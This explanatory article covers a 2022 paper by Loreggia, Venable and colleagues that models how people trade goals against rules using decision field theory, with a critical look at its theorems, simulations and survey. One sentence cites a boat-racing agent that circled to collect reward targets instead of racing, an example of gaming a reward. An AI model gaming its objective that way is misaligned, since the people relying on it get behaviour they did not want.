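# K. Brent Venable and "Making Human-Like Moral Decisions": modelling how people trade rules against goals

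## The question and the earlier work on preferences and ethics

*Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* is a 2022 paper about how people weigh rules against goals, and about an AI agent meant to weigh them the same way. Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Taher Rahgooy, Francesca Rossi, Biplav Srivastava and Kristen Brent Venable presented it at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in Oxford. They open by asking whether people always obey traffic rules or break the speed limit in an emergency. The answer presumably depends on the case, and they wanted an agent that reproduces the human pattern move by move. They based its deliberation on multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model of choice.

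Venable studies how a computer can represent people's preferences and reason with them. The University of West Florida's faculty page lists her as the first director of its doctoral programme in intelligent systems and robotics, after posts at the University of Padova and at Tulane University in New Orleans. She is also a senior research scientist at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). Venable told Smiley-Height (2025), in *IHMC speaker to discuss artificial intelligence*, that Rossi joined the Padova faculty while she was studying mathematics there, and that she wrote her master's thesis with Rossi. By 2004 Venable, Walsh and Rossi, who later moved to IBM, were working out how to combine several people's preferences by voting, in *CP nets*.

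The emergency example is older than the 2022 paper. Travis (2017), in *Rules of the road for self-driving cars*, interviewed Venable at Tulane and described a self-driving car whose driver has a heart attack miles from a hospital. Should the car keep to the speed limit, break it, or call 911? Venable said that frameworks for "moral preferences" already existed, but researchers still had to settle how to embed them in vehicles, which ethics to follow and "how much weight to put on the moral requirements". That weight later became an explicit number in the agent. Rossi (2017) also lists a 2016 course Venable taught at Tulane, "Ethics for Artificial Intelligence".

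In 2025, before a public lecture, Venable told Smiley-Height that models of human thinking from psychology and cognitive science can inspire advances in AI, and that AI can help scientists test theories of the mind. MDFT is an example of the first, since psychologists devised it to explain human choices and Venable's group built it into an agent.

"Making Human-Like Moral Decisions" describes how people behave without relying on a theory of right action, a narrower purpose than its title may suggest. Loreggia and colleagues hope that machines will one day alert people who are about to make an unethical move. Such a machine would have to predict what the person will do, and the 2022 work attempts only that prediction. It therefore does not use methods that compute the best way to reach a goal with the fewest violations. People take shortcuts, and their choices are biased and noisy, so an optimal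 agent would predict them badly.

To warn somebody, a machine must predict a move and also judge that it is wrong. The only standard for that judgment in the 2022 model is the list of rules somebody gave it. A machine that issued an alert for every predicted violation would also warn the driver racing to the hospital. The authors present the alerting system as a long-term goal and do not build one.

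### Preferences and ethical priorities as CP-nets

Four of the six authors (Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable) had earlier worked on a different way to compare ethics with personal preferences. That work grew out of *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, a 2016 position paper by Venable, Rossi, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene and others. They expected that people and machines would need to agree on shared decisions, for example in driving and health care. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable then argued in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* that such decisions should match human moral values as well as serve the overall goal.

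Their tool was the CP-net (conditional preference network), a graph of statements of the form "if A, then I prefer B to C, other things equal". *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a diner who prefers red wine to white if the meal is meat. The statement compares only meals that are the same except for the wine. CP-nets are attractive because a few such statements can fix a ranking of a great many outcomes.

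Suppose a diner prefers meat to vegetables, red wine with meat, and white wine with vegetables. These statements rank the four possible meals, from best to worst:

1. meat with red
2. meat with white
3. vegetables with white
4. vegetables with red

A second CP-net can represent an ethical priority. It has the same wine preferences but puts vegetables above meat, so it ranks vegetables with white wine first, then vegetables with red, meat with red, and meat with white.

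The distance between the two CP-nets is the share of pairs on which their rankings disagree (statisticians call the number of such pairs Kendall's tau distance). Four meals make six pairs. The two rankings agree on the pair of meat meals and the pair of vegetable meals but reverse the other four, so the distance is 4/6, or about 0.67. Identical nets have distance 0 and fully opposed ones distance 1. If both nets ranked meat above vegetables but had opposite wine preferences for each dish, only two pairs would be reversed and the distance would be 2/6, or about 0.33. A disagreement about a feature that others depend on therefore tends to count for more. Some CP-nets leave certain outcomes unranked. If only one of the two nets ranks a pair, that pair adds a penalty of at least a half and less than one.

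The exact count soon becomes slow to compute, because each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of outcomes. Nine features already give 512 outcomes and over 130,000 pairs. Loreggia and colleagues therefore devised two approximations that work from the preference statements themselves, without the full ranking. For nine features, the exact distance took about 33 seconds to compute and the approximations took 27 milliseconds. In tests of which of two CP-nets was closer to a third, the better approximation was wrong about 9% of the time and the other about 13%. These tests used randomly generated CP-nets because real-world data was lacking. They support the arithmetic but do not show whether anybody's moral priorities fit into a CP-net.

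*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), a one-page conference abstract by the same four authors, states that ethical principles should override preferences where the two conflict. Rossi and Mattei's *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2019) gives the clearest account of how a machine should use the distance between the preference net and the ethics net. If the distance is below a first threshold, the agent follows the preferences. If it is above, the agent goes down the person's own ranking until it finds a decision close enough to the ethical one, as defined by a second threshold. For the diner above, the distance would exceed a first threshold of 0.5. If the second threshold were strict enough to exclude both meat meals, the agent would stop at vegetables with white wine, the diner's third choice and the ethics net's first.

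The diner in that toy case gives up a fair amount, but the loss seems to be smaller in general. Loreggia (2018), in a longer text with the same title as the abstract, reported experiments in which following the ethical principles did not significantly lower the quality of decisions, judged by the person's own preferences. How much a person gives up must depend on where somebody sets the thresholds, though, and the formalism does not specify where to set them.

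In *Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems*, a 2020 book chapter, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues restated the case for the framework, arguing that AI systems should follow the constraints and ethical principles a human would, and so need tools to check whether preferences are compatible with them. In *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, Rossi and Loreggia (2019) gave a practical reason for storing preferences and ethical principles separately. Different parties can then supply them, and a designer can decide later how to combine them.

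Rossi and Mattei named the wider programme "ethically bounded AI". An agent needs some freedom to find its own path to a goal, and they proposed that ethical principles set the limits of that freedom. They were concerned about systems that reach a goal in ways nobody wanted, such as a boat-racing agent that circled to hit the same reward targets instead of racing. Besides CP-nets, they described a data-driven approach in which an agent learns one policy from rewards and another from examples of acceptable behaviour, and a designer adjusts a parameter to move between the two. The 2022 agent's mechanism developed from this data-driven approach.

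### Goals and rules in a Markov decision process

A CP-net ranks complete decisions, but driving to a hospital takes many small ones. Researchers model such tasks with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for each transition. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to goal, and its value is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

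The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally from then on. Loreggia and colleagues turn Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number $e$ to the power of each Q-value and divides by the sum:

$$p(a_i) = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

Three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The best action is the most likely, but the others can still be chosen. The conversion also puts two sets of Q-values from worlds with very different rewards on a common scale.

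The rules enter as costs. The authors start from a nominal world, which has only the goal and the ordinary cost of moving, and make a constrained world by adding a penalty to every transition that breaks a rule. A hard constraint allows no violation at all. A soft one has a finite penalty, and the agent tries to keep the sum of penalties low. (The vocabulary has a history in the group: Domshlak, Prestwich and colleagues (2006), in *Hard and soft constraints for reasoning about qualitative conditional preferences*, a paper with Rossi and Venable among its authors, used solvers for hard and soft constraints to reason about CP-nets.)

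There are three types of constraint, and the authors illustrate each with a driver who is short of time:

- An action constraint is a rule against doing something, such as driving the wrong way.
- An occupancy constraint is a rule against being somewhere, such as on a sidewalk.
- A feature constraint is a rule against acting where the surroundings have a certain property, such as using a lane reserved for public transport.

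The optimal policy in the nominal world gets the driver to the destination as fast as possible by any route, including sidewalks, while the optimal policy in the constrained world gets the driver there safely.

Loreggia and colleagues link constraints on actions to deontological rules, which forbid an act as such ("don't kill"), and constraints on states to consequentialist policies, which rule out certain results but leave the act open. The match is loose. A soft constraint only adds a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh, and a strict deontologist would not accept that as the same rule. Consequentialists usually rank all outcomes rather than just banning a few. The labels are best read as a sign of which rules the format can express.

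### Learning the rules from demonstrations

Most of this framework was in place a year earlier. In September 2021, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues addressed a harder version of the problem in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, where the agent is not given the rules. The agent has to infer the penalties from its knowledge of the nominal world and a record of trajectories from the constrained one.

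Inferring rewards from behaviour goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning, and its standing difficulty is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Glazier and colleagues narrowed the search by treating the nominal reward as known and putting everything else down to constraints:

$$R^{C} = R^{N} - R^{R}$$

Here $R^C$ is the reward in the constrained world, $R^N$ the nominal reward and $R^R$ the learned penalty. If each step reduces the reward by 4 and travellers regularly take two extra steps to avoid a certain square, a penalty of more than 8 on that square would explain the detour.

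The method fits the penalties by trial and correction, assuming that the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward. It compares how often each feature of the grid would occur in an agent's trajectories under the current penalties with how often it occurred in the demonstrations. If a feature occurs too often in the agent's trajectories, the method raises its penalty. The test grids had 92 features: 81 squares, eight directions of movement and three colours. Because each feature has its own penalty, an agent that has learned to avoid blue squares on one grid can also avoid them on another.

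Penalties vary in size, but sometimes one wants to know whether a rule exists at all. Glazier and colleagues use an S-shaped curve to convert the penalty into the probability that it does. The curve is scaled by $\sigma$, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. A penalty of $\sigma$ gives a probability of 0.5, and a penalty of $3\sigma$ gives 0.88.

They tested the method on ten independent sets of 100 demonstrations. For hard constraints in a world without chance, it did better than an earlier method by Scobee and Sastry when there were few demonstrations, and about as well when there were more. They also tested it on soft constraints in a world where actions sometimes fail. With the best setting of the error threshold, the method almost never inferred a constraint that didn't exist and rarely underestimated a real one. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues published this learning method on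 its own in February 2022, in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, and named ethically bounded AI as its goal. They argued that the method's advantage is that experts need not write the norms into the reward function beforehand.

The second half of the 2021 paper matters most here. It already contained the MDFT orchestrator, which combines the goal-seeking policy with the constraint-respecting one, the main theorems about it, and simulations comparing it with simpler methods. It had no human data. The demonstrations in those comparisons came from an optimal policy that the researchers had computed for the constrained world, so "human-like" rested entirely on the reputation of MDFT as a psychological theory. The paper listed experiments with people as future work.

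The 2022 paper carried out that plan, with Srivastava added as an author and Glazier no longer listed. The authors now supply the constraints instead of learning them, although their account of the simulations still mentions "the learned constrained world". They also put more emphasis on ethics. The 2021 abstract used the terms collective norms and personal objectives, while the 2022 abstract uses ethical values and deontological and consequentialist constraints. The mathematics barely changes, and the main addition is the survey of human choices.

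The 2022 agent shares the long-term aim of the CP-net framework but not its formalism. Loreggia and colleagues cite the 2020 chapter when they propose that machines should warn people about unethical moves, and both projects represent personal goals and ethical rules separately. But the 2022 model uses numerical rewards and probabilities instead of conditional preference statements and a threshold on the distance between two rankings. Under the 2018 principle, ethics takes priority when the conflict is serious enough, whereas the 2022 agent should break a rule about as often as people would. The 2022 work is better described as a second project by largely the same people, one that models the conflict the first project was meant to settle.

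## How the agent chooses, and what the proofs establish

Multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT) models a choice as preferences that build up over time. A person considers one aspect of the options, then another, and each moment of attention shifts their preferences a little until they choose an option. The psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published decision field theory in 1993 to explain choices between two options with uncertain outcomes. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, extended it to three or more options. Without the shifts of attention, the random noise and the competition between options, their model ranks options by a weighted sum of their attributes, as classical decision theory does.

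### One deliberation, step by step

Loreggia and colleagues explain the model with a student choosing lunch in a cafeteria. The evaluation matrix $M$ holds the student's opinion of each dish. Its rows are salad, burrito and vegetable pasta, and its columns are taste and health:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\5&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

At each step the student thinks about only one attribute, which is taste with probability 0.55 and health with probability 0.45. These probabilities are the attention weights. The attention vector $W(t)$ is $(1,0)$ for taste and $(0,1)$ for health.

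The contrast matrix $C$ turns scores into comparisons by subtracting from each dish's score the average score of the other two:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad V(t)=C\,M\,W(t)$$

The result, $V(t)$, is the valence, or momentary advantage, of each dish. If the student thinks about taste first, the salad's valence is $1-(5+2)/2=-2.5$, the burrito's is 3.5 and the pasta's is −1. Valences always sum to zero, so one dish's valence can rise only if another's falls.

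Preferences start at zero and accumulate by the rule

$$P(t+1)=S\,P(t)+V(t+1)$$

where $S$ is the feedback matrix. In this example,

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0&-0.0405\\0&0.9&-0.0047\\-0.0405&-0.0047&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries mean that each dish keeps 90% of its previous preference. The negative entries represent lateral inhibition, in which a high preference for one dish lowers the preferences for the others. This effect is strongest between similar dishes, and salad and pasta are the most similar here.

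If the student thinks about health next, the new valences are 3, −3 and 0. The salad's total becomes $0.9\times(-2.5)+(-0.0405)\times(-1)+3$, or about 0.79. The burrito falls to about 0.15 and the pasta is at −0.82, so the salad has overtaken the burrito. The pasta raised the salad's total slightly, because a negative preference multiplied by a negative link is positive.

The process can end in two ways. The student can stop after a fixed number of steps and take the dish that is ahead, which is the burrito after one step and the salad after two. Or the student can take the first dish to reach a threshold. With a threshold of 3, the burrito would win at the first step, before the student considered health. The order of attention may differ on another run and lead to a different dish, so the model gives each dish a probability.

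The inhibition values come from a formula that matters later for one of the proofs. Rahgooy, Venable and Busemeyer, in *Learning preferences in an accumulation-to-threshold model of decision making*, use the same cafeteria example and set the link between two different options $i$ and $j$ to

$$S_{ij}=-\varphi_2\,e^{-\varphi_1 D_{ij}^2}$$

with $\varphi_1=0.01$ and $\varphi_2=0.1$. Here $D_{ij}$ measures how far apart the options are. If one option is better by $x$ on one attribute and worse by $x$ on the other, $D$ is $2x^2$. If it is better by $x$ on both, $D$ is ten times as large, which is meant to reflect how quickly people discard an option that is worse in every respect. This way of measuring distance goes back to Hotaling, Busemeyer and Li, who put it forward in a comment on *Preference reversal in multiattribute choice* (2010), an analysis of decision field theory by Tsetsos, Usher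 and Chater.

### What the theory was built to explain

Psychologists value MDFT because it accounts for three findings at once. Roe and colleagues illustrate these findings with cars that differ in quality and running costs.

- **Similarity effect.** Suppose 55% of buyers prefer a high-quality car to an economical one. If a second high-quality car much like the first comes on the market, the two split their buyers at 27.5% each, and the economical car becomes the most popular with 45%. In MDFT the similar cars rise and fall together as attention moves, so they compete for the same moments.
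- **Attraction effect.** Adding a car that is slightly worse than the first in both respects makes people choose the first car more often. In one of Roe and colleagues' calculations its probability rose from 0.50 to 0.69. The inferior car's preference becomes negative and lifts its near neighbour, as the pasta lifted the salad.
- **Compromise effect.** When a third car lies between two extremes, people choose it more often than either extreme, even though each pair of cars on its own divides buyers evenly.

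A theory in which people choose by the fixed value of each option cannot produce the similarity effect, because under such a theory a new option should not reverse the order of the old ones. Roe and colleagues checked only that their model predicts the correct direction of each effect. The published experiments had too few participants and conditions for a numerical test.

These findings concern choice in general and come largely from research on consumer products. None of them is about whether a person feels bound by a rule. Building a moral agent on MDFT assumes that people weigh speed against a traffic law much as they weigh a product's quality against its running costs. That seems reasonable for minor rules. It is less obvious for rules that people refuse to trade against anything, although the model can represent such a person by giving all of the attention to the rules.

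### Three ways to combine the goal with the rules

To apply the theory, Loreggia and colleagues replace dishes with actions and replace taste and health with two policies. The score $s_n(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ under the best policy for the nominal world, and $s_c(a)$ is its probability under the best policy for the constrained world. Loreggia and colleagues compare three orchestrators, the components that turn the two sets of scores into one move.

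The greedy orchestrator (G-O) takes the action with the highest single score in either world:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\,\max\{s_c(a),\,s_n(a)\}$$

This method has no weights and always makes the same choice in the same state. In the 2021 version, Glazier and colleagues defined it with raw Q-values instead of probabilities. Penalties can only lower a Q-value, so that version would in effect always follow the nominal policy and ignore the rules. With probabilities, the method follows the policy from whichever world, with or without the rules, has one action that stands out more clearly.

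The weighted-average orchestrator (WA-O) mixes the two policies and draws an action at random from the mixture:

$$p_{WA}(a)=w_n\,s_n(a)+w_c\,s_c(a),\qquad w_n+w_c=1$$

The MDFT orchestrator (MDFT-O) puts $s_n$ and $s_c$ into the two columns of $M$ and runs a whole deliberation before every move. The weights $w_n$ and $w_c$ are now the probabilities that the agent attends to the goal or to the constraints, respectively, at each step of the deliberation.

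### The greedy theorem and the compromise theorem

Loreggia and colleagues compare the orchestrators by which probabilities over the available actions each one can produce in a single state. The result depends heavily on whether the scores are fixed by the problem or can be chosen freely, and the proofs are not consistent about which applies.

Under Theorem 1, MDFT-O and WA-O can both model anything that G-O can. The theorem's statement in the 2022 paper is missing some words, but Glazier and colleagues give it in full. The proof gives the greedy action a score of 1 in both worlds and every other action 0, so both orchestrators must pick it. This only works if the scores can be chosen freely. With the agent's real scores, WA-O will sometimes choose another action, because softmax gives every action some probability. MDFT-O can still match G-O with those scores by putting all its attention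 on the world that contains the highest one.

MDFT-O can produce some distributions that WA-O cannot (Theorem 2). The proof uses three actions. For example, action 1 could be the safe road, action 3 the fast road and action 2 a road in between. For actions 1, 2 and 3 in order, the nominal scores are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained scores are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The weights are 0.55 for the goal and 0.45 for the constraints.

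WA-O chooses the middle road with probability 1/3 whatever the weights, because both of that road's scores are 1/3. The other two roads share the remaining 2/3, so at least one of them has a probability of 1/3 or more, and the middle road can never be the single most likely choice. Loreggia and colleagues then argue from the compromise effect that people would favour the middle road, and that MDFT would too. They cite a survey of decision field theory for this but do not work out the model's choices.

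The printed equations give a different result. When the agent attends to the goal, the valences of the three roads are −1/4, 0 and 1/4. When it attends to the constraints, they are 1/4, 0 and −1/4. The middle road's valence is zero in both cases, so it never changes that road's preference. Inhibition doesn't change it either, because the two extreme roads always have equal and opposite preferences, so their effects on the middle road cancel out. The middle road's preference stays at zero while one of the extremes is above zero, so it can never win outright.

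| | Action 1 (safe) | Action 2 (middle) | Action 3 (fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal score | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Constrained score | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| WA-O | 0.317 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| MDFT-O after 1 step | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| MDFT-O after 25 steps | 0.31 | 0 | 0.69 |

The MDFT-O rows follow from the printed equations, with the cafeteria constants for $S$. Theorem 2 still holds, provided the scores are fixed. WA-O cannot copy MDFT-O here because it always gives the middle road a probability of 1/3, while MDFT-O gives it 0. But MDFT-O differs by avoiding the compromise, which is the opposite of the reason given in the proof.

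The last row also shows that the same weights have different effects in the two orchestrators. In one, giving the goal 55% of the attention leads the agent to choose the fast road in 69% of runs after 25 steps, because the world that has received more attention determines the choice. In the other, WA-O, the same weights barely favour the fast road.

### Whether noise brings the compromise back

Roe and colleagues got a compromise effect from MDFT by using a second form of the valence equation, with an extra random term that is missing here. The term represents passing attention to irrelevant attributes. The average preference for the middle option stays at zero in their model too, and the effect comes from inhibition acting on the random fluctuations. When preference for the middle option rises, it pushes both extremes down, and when it falls, both recover. The middle option therefore tends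 to beat both extremes or neither, while the extremes, which hardly affect each other, more often beat just one rival. In a simulation of 1,000 decision makers with this noise, the middle option won 48% of the time and the extremes 27% and 25%.

Rahgooy and colleagues' account of how to fit MDFT to data also includes a noise term, which Loreggia and colleagues' equation leaves out. Restoring it would give the middle road some chance of being chosen, but would not by itself make it the most likely choice.

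The other requirement is that the extremes inhibit each other much less than they inhibit the middle. Roe and colleagues used links of −0.025 between neighbours and −0.001 between extremes, a ratio of 25 to 1, and in the simulation the ratio was 50 to 1. The cafeteria constants were suited to scores from 1 to 5, but the agent's scores are probabilities between 0 and 1. On that scale, the formula treats all three roads as almost identical. For the scores in Theorem 2, $D$ is about 0.06 between neighbours and 0.22 between the extremes, and the formula gives an inhibition of 0.100 in both cases. When the links are this close to equal, noise can raise the middle road's probability towards 1/3 but not noticeably past it. A ratio of 25 to 1 would need a $\varphi_1$ of about 70 instead of 0.01.

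The 2022 paper says only that the agent's $S$ follows the standard method, and gives no other constants. The authors may have used settings under which the compromise effect appears, but the proof does not include them. An agent built from the printed description never chooses the middle option in the paper's own example.

### Is MDFT-O more general?

Theorem 3 states that any distribution over the actions can be produced by some MDFT model. In the construction, each action has its own attribute, on which it scores 1 and all the others score 0. The probability of attending to each attribute equals the target probability of its action, and the model stops after one step. If the target probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the model attends to the second attribute half the time and then picks the second action.

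The proof is correct, but the model in it only picks an action at random with fixed probabilities. It doesn't accumulate preferences or use inhibition, and its attributes have nothing to do with goals or rules. It also needs as many attributes as there are actions, up to eight on the paper's grids, while MDFT-O has two. With two attributes and a single step, an agent can choose at most two different actions unless scores are tied.

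*Extending MDFT-RNN to Multi-Attribute Decisions* (Tate, Venable and Fries, July 2026) presents a version of the fitting method with a new distance measure for options with many attributes. The paper applies it to a game in which people repeatedly decide whether to attack or withdraw. This version makes MDFT agents with more attributes more practical, but it does not change what a two-attribute agent can express.

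Loreggia and colleagues infer from Theorem 3 that MDFT-O can express everything WA-O can, but add that it "remains an open theoretical question" whether this holds with only two attributes. Yet they say in their introduction that they prove the agent "strictly more general than other orchestrators".

That claim does not hold for WA-O on either reading. If the scores are free, WA-O can produce any target distribution, because when both sets of scores equal the target, so does their average. No orchestrator can be more general. If the scores are fixed, the example from Theorem 2 shows that each orchestrator can do something the other cannot. WA-O gives the middle road a probability of 1/3, while MDFT-O as printed gives it zero whatever the weights, except in exact ties. The comparison with G-O is safer, since MDFT-O can reproduce G-O's choices and can also vary them.

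### The numerical check

"Making Human-Like Moral Decisions" reports a test instead of a proof for two attributes. Venable and colleagues generated 100 random WA-O distributions and drew 100 choices from each. They then kept the scores fixed and looked for attention weights that would make MDFT-O choose in the same way.

They adapted code from Rahgooy and Venable's 2019 method for recovering an MDFT model from a person's choices. This is hard because an observer sees what the person chose but not what they were thinking about at each step. The method treats MDFT as a recurrent neural network, in which one pass through the network is one step of deliberation. In an example from Rahgooy and colleagues, the real person chose three options 3, 2 and 5 times, and the model's simulated runs chose them 6, 1 and 3 times. The method keeps the three runs that favoured the first option most strongly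 and relabels the other three, one as a choice of the second option and two as choices of the third. It then adjusts the model to make the new labels more likely, and repeats.

In the paper's simulations, the learning method recovered the attention weights almost perfectly when the scores were known. When it had to learn both the scores and the weights, it still matched the choices well but recovered the weights less accurately, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour.

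For the 100 WA-O distributions, Loreggia and colleagues trained MDFT-O for 300 rounds, with 25 steps per deliberation. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and fitted distributions was 0.024, with a standard error of 0.0013. They conclude that MDFT-O can learn to replicate any choice distribution of WA-O.

A divergence of 0.024 is small but not negligible, about the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 70% of the time. An average over random cases also cannot establish a claim about every case. With the equations as printed, no attention weights bring MDFT-O closer than about 0.13 to the WA-O distribution in the table above, more than five times the average in the test. The adapted code could do better on that example if it kept the noise term. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that MDFT-O can usually come fairly close to WA-O.

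## What the simulations and the human survey found

A trip takes many choices, so small differences between the orchestrators can add up. Loreggia and colleagues measured this on simulated grids, where an agent moves one square at a time in any of eight directions until it reaches a goal. The agent loses 4 points for a straight move, 4√2 (about 5.7) for a diagonal move and 50 for each broken rule, and it earns 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten fails and sends the agent in a random direction.

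With these penalties, one violation lowers the score as much as twelve and a half straight moves. An agent maximizing its score will therefore take almost any detour that avoids a violation.

### Better scores on random grids

Venable and colleagues generated 100 random worlds, each in a nominal and a constrained version, and computed the best policy for both. They then varied the weights in steps of 0.1 and ran 200 trajectories for every combination of world, weights and orchestrator. MDFT-O, which simulates deliberation before each move, reached the goal in fewer steps, broke fewer rules and collected lower penalties than WA-O, which draws each move from the weighted average of the two policies.

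A fourth measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each agent's trajectories and those of the optimal policy in the constrained world. MDFT-O's advantage was largest when the constraints had most of the weight. Loreggia and colleagues explain that a high weight makes MDFT-O consider only the constraints for most of its deliberation, whereas averaging weakens their influence.

A simpler explanation is that WA-O draws its moves at random and MDFT-O mostly takes the best one. Suppose the goal is five squares away along a diagonal on an empty grid. Ignoring failed moves and discounting, a straight move towards the goal lowers the total score by about 2.3 points compared with a diagonal one. Softmax turns that gap into a probability of about 0.84 for the diagonal move and 0.08 for each of the two straight ones. WA-O would therefore take a slower path about one time in six, even with all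 its weight on one policy. MDFT-O with all its attention on one world always takes the best move, as the authors note. Dilution cannot explain a gap in this case, because WA-O has only one policy and so nothing to average.

Much the same seems to happen between the extremes. With the cafeteria constants, any two actions inhibit each other by about 0.1, unless one scores far higher in both worlds. Inhibition of 0.1 exactly offsets the 10% of its preference that each action loses at every step, so the preferences add up. After 25 steps, the winner is the action with the highest average score, weighted by the number of steps the agent spent on each world. As printed, MDFT-O is therefore close to an agent that computes WA-O's average and takes the top action, with some random variation in the weights. Venable and colleagues did not test an agent that does this without modelling deliberation.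 If such an agent matched MDFT-O, the theory of deliberation would have contributed little to these results.

"Making Human-Like Moral Decisions" argues against using optimal methods to imitate people. By that reasoning, shorter paths and fewer violations make MDFT-O a better navigator but don't show whether anyone navigates like it. Its closeness to the optimal constrained policy might even count against it as a model of people.

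### The survey of 185 people

Loreggia and colleagues collected human data on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They took one nine-by-nine grid and wrote a question for each of its 81 squares. Each question described an intersection with up to eight roads. Each road had one score for how fast it was, though possibly unsafe, and another for how safe it was, though possibly slow. They split the questions into nine sets of nine and paid a dollar per set. 185 people took part, which gave about 21 answers per square.

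People in the survey saw the same scores that the agent used. A road's speed score was the probability of the corresponding move under the nominal policy, multiplied by 100, and its safety score was calculated the same way from the constrained policy. The survey therefore tests only how people combine the scores. That is a reasonable step to isolate, but it leaves out how people notice a rule and decide how much it matters.

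As described in the paper, the survey questions mention no rule or emergency, and they leave out the driver racing to hospital, whose case motivated the work. A participant who picked the safer road may have been respecting a norm or just avoiding an accident. Some of the same colleagues, without Venable, asked about an actual rule in a separate study of cutting in line.

No participant travelled across the whole grid. The authors built the journeys afterwards, using the share of participants' choices each road received at a square as the probability of taking it. They started at the initial square and picked each move at random according to these probabilities until they reached the goal. They repeated this 200 times and called the results "human trajectories".

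With 21 answers per square, the shares are rough, and a share of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Pooling the answers is a more serious problem. If half the participants always took the fast road and the other half always took the safe one, a traveller simulated from the pooled shares would mix the two in all but one of every 512 trips with ten such choices, on average, even though no participant ever did. People may also link their choices over a trip, for example by allowing themselves one violation and then taking more care, which isolated questions cannot show.

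### How close MDFT-O came to the human trajectories

MDFT-O was closer to the human trajectories than WA-O at every weighting. This is the survey's firmest result because it does not depend on the choice of weights. It may still have the same simple cause as the result on the random grids. If one road scores 84 for speed and 80 for safety and the others score almost nothing, nearly everybody will presumably take it. WA-O would send at least 16% of travellers down another road, whatever its weights. People who pick the better-looking road will resemble any agent that does the same, whether or not they deliberate as MDFT describes. The authors compared no other cognitive model with the human data.

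The best fit came with a weight of 0.2 on the goal and 0.8 on the constraints, where the JS divergence was 0.262. "Making Human-Like Moral Decisions" concludes that its agent "faithfully" mimics human trajectories. That is too strong, because 0.262 is a large gap whether the divergence is calculated with natural or base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.69, and the divergence between a fair coin and one that always lands heads is 0.22. With base-2 logarithms, those figures are 1 and 0.31. Part of the gap may be chance, since 200 trajectories are a small sample of all the possible routes. Comparing one batch of human trajectories with another would have shown how much, but the paper reports no such comparison.

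They also chose the best weights on the same data they used to measure the fit. The risk of overfitting is modest because they had only one number to set, in steps of 0.1, but they did not check whether weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would predict the choices of new people or choices on a new grid.

Loreggia and colleagues interpret the weights as a sign that participants cared much more about driving safely than about reaching the destination no matter what. It is plausible that safety mattered more to them, but nobody who chose the slow road in this survey arrived late, so participants could choose safety without giving up the goal. The size of the weights also means little outside the model, because the same weights can produce very different behaviour in another model. In the earlier example of a safe, a middle and a fast road, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give safety four times as much attention.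 With those weights, MDFT-O would take the safe road in more than 99.9% of runs after 25 steps, while WA-O would take it 43% of the time.

### Whether moral preferences hold still

A weight fitted to past choices helps to predict new ones only if people keep choosing the same way. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested this on a graver problem: which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each, spread over up to two weeks. Every session repeated six of the comparisons twice. People changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and more often when the comparison involved many trade-offs.

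The models fitted to each of these people also agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Prediction errors were 5–16% higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable.

"Making Human-Like Moral Decisions" has a good reply to part of this. MDFT treats choice as variable, so the same person with the same weights can choose differently on another day. Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable when the comparison was hard for that person and when people took longer to respond. An accumulation model would produce both patterns. When the options are nearly balanced, preferences take longer to reach a threshold, and the order in which attention happens to move determines which option is chosen.

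That reply does not cover people who change how they decide. Some participants in the kidney study came to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on, and a model with fixed attention weights cannot represent that change. It would need refitting, and someone would have to decide whether the later preferences reflect more thought or just fatigue. The latest preferences are probably the right ones to use in a system that only predicts, but the choice is harder for a system that advises people on ethics.

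Interviews suggest a different difficulty. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain their kidney allocation decisions aloud. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One participant compared the years of life each patient would gain, and considered the number of dependents only if the years were close. Four changed their minds during the conversation. Some treated fairness as a firm limit and others treated it as one consideration among several, much like the difference between a hard and a soft constraint.

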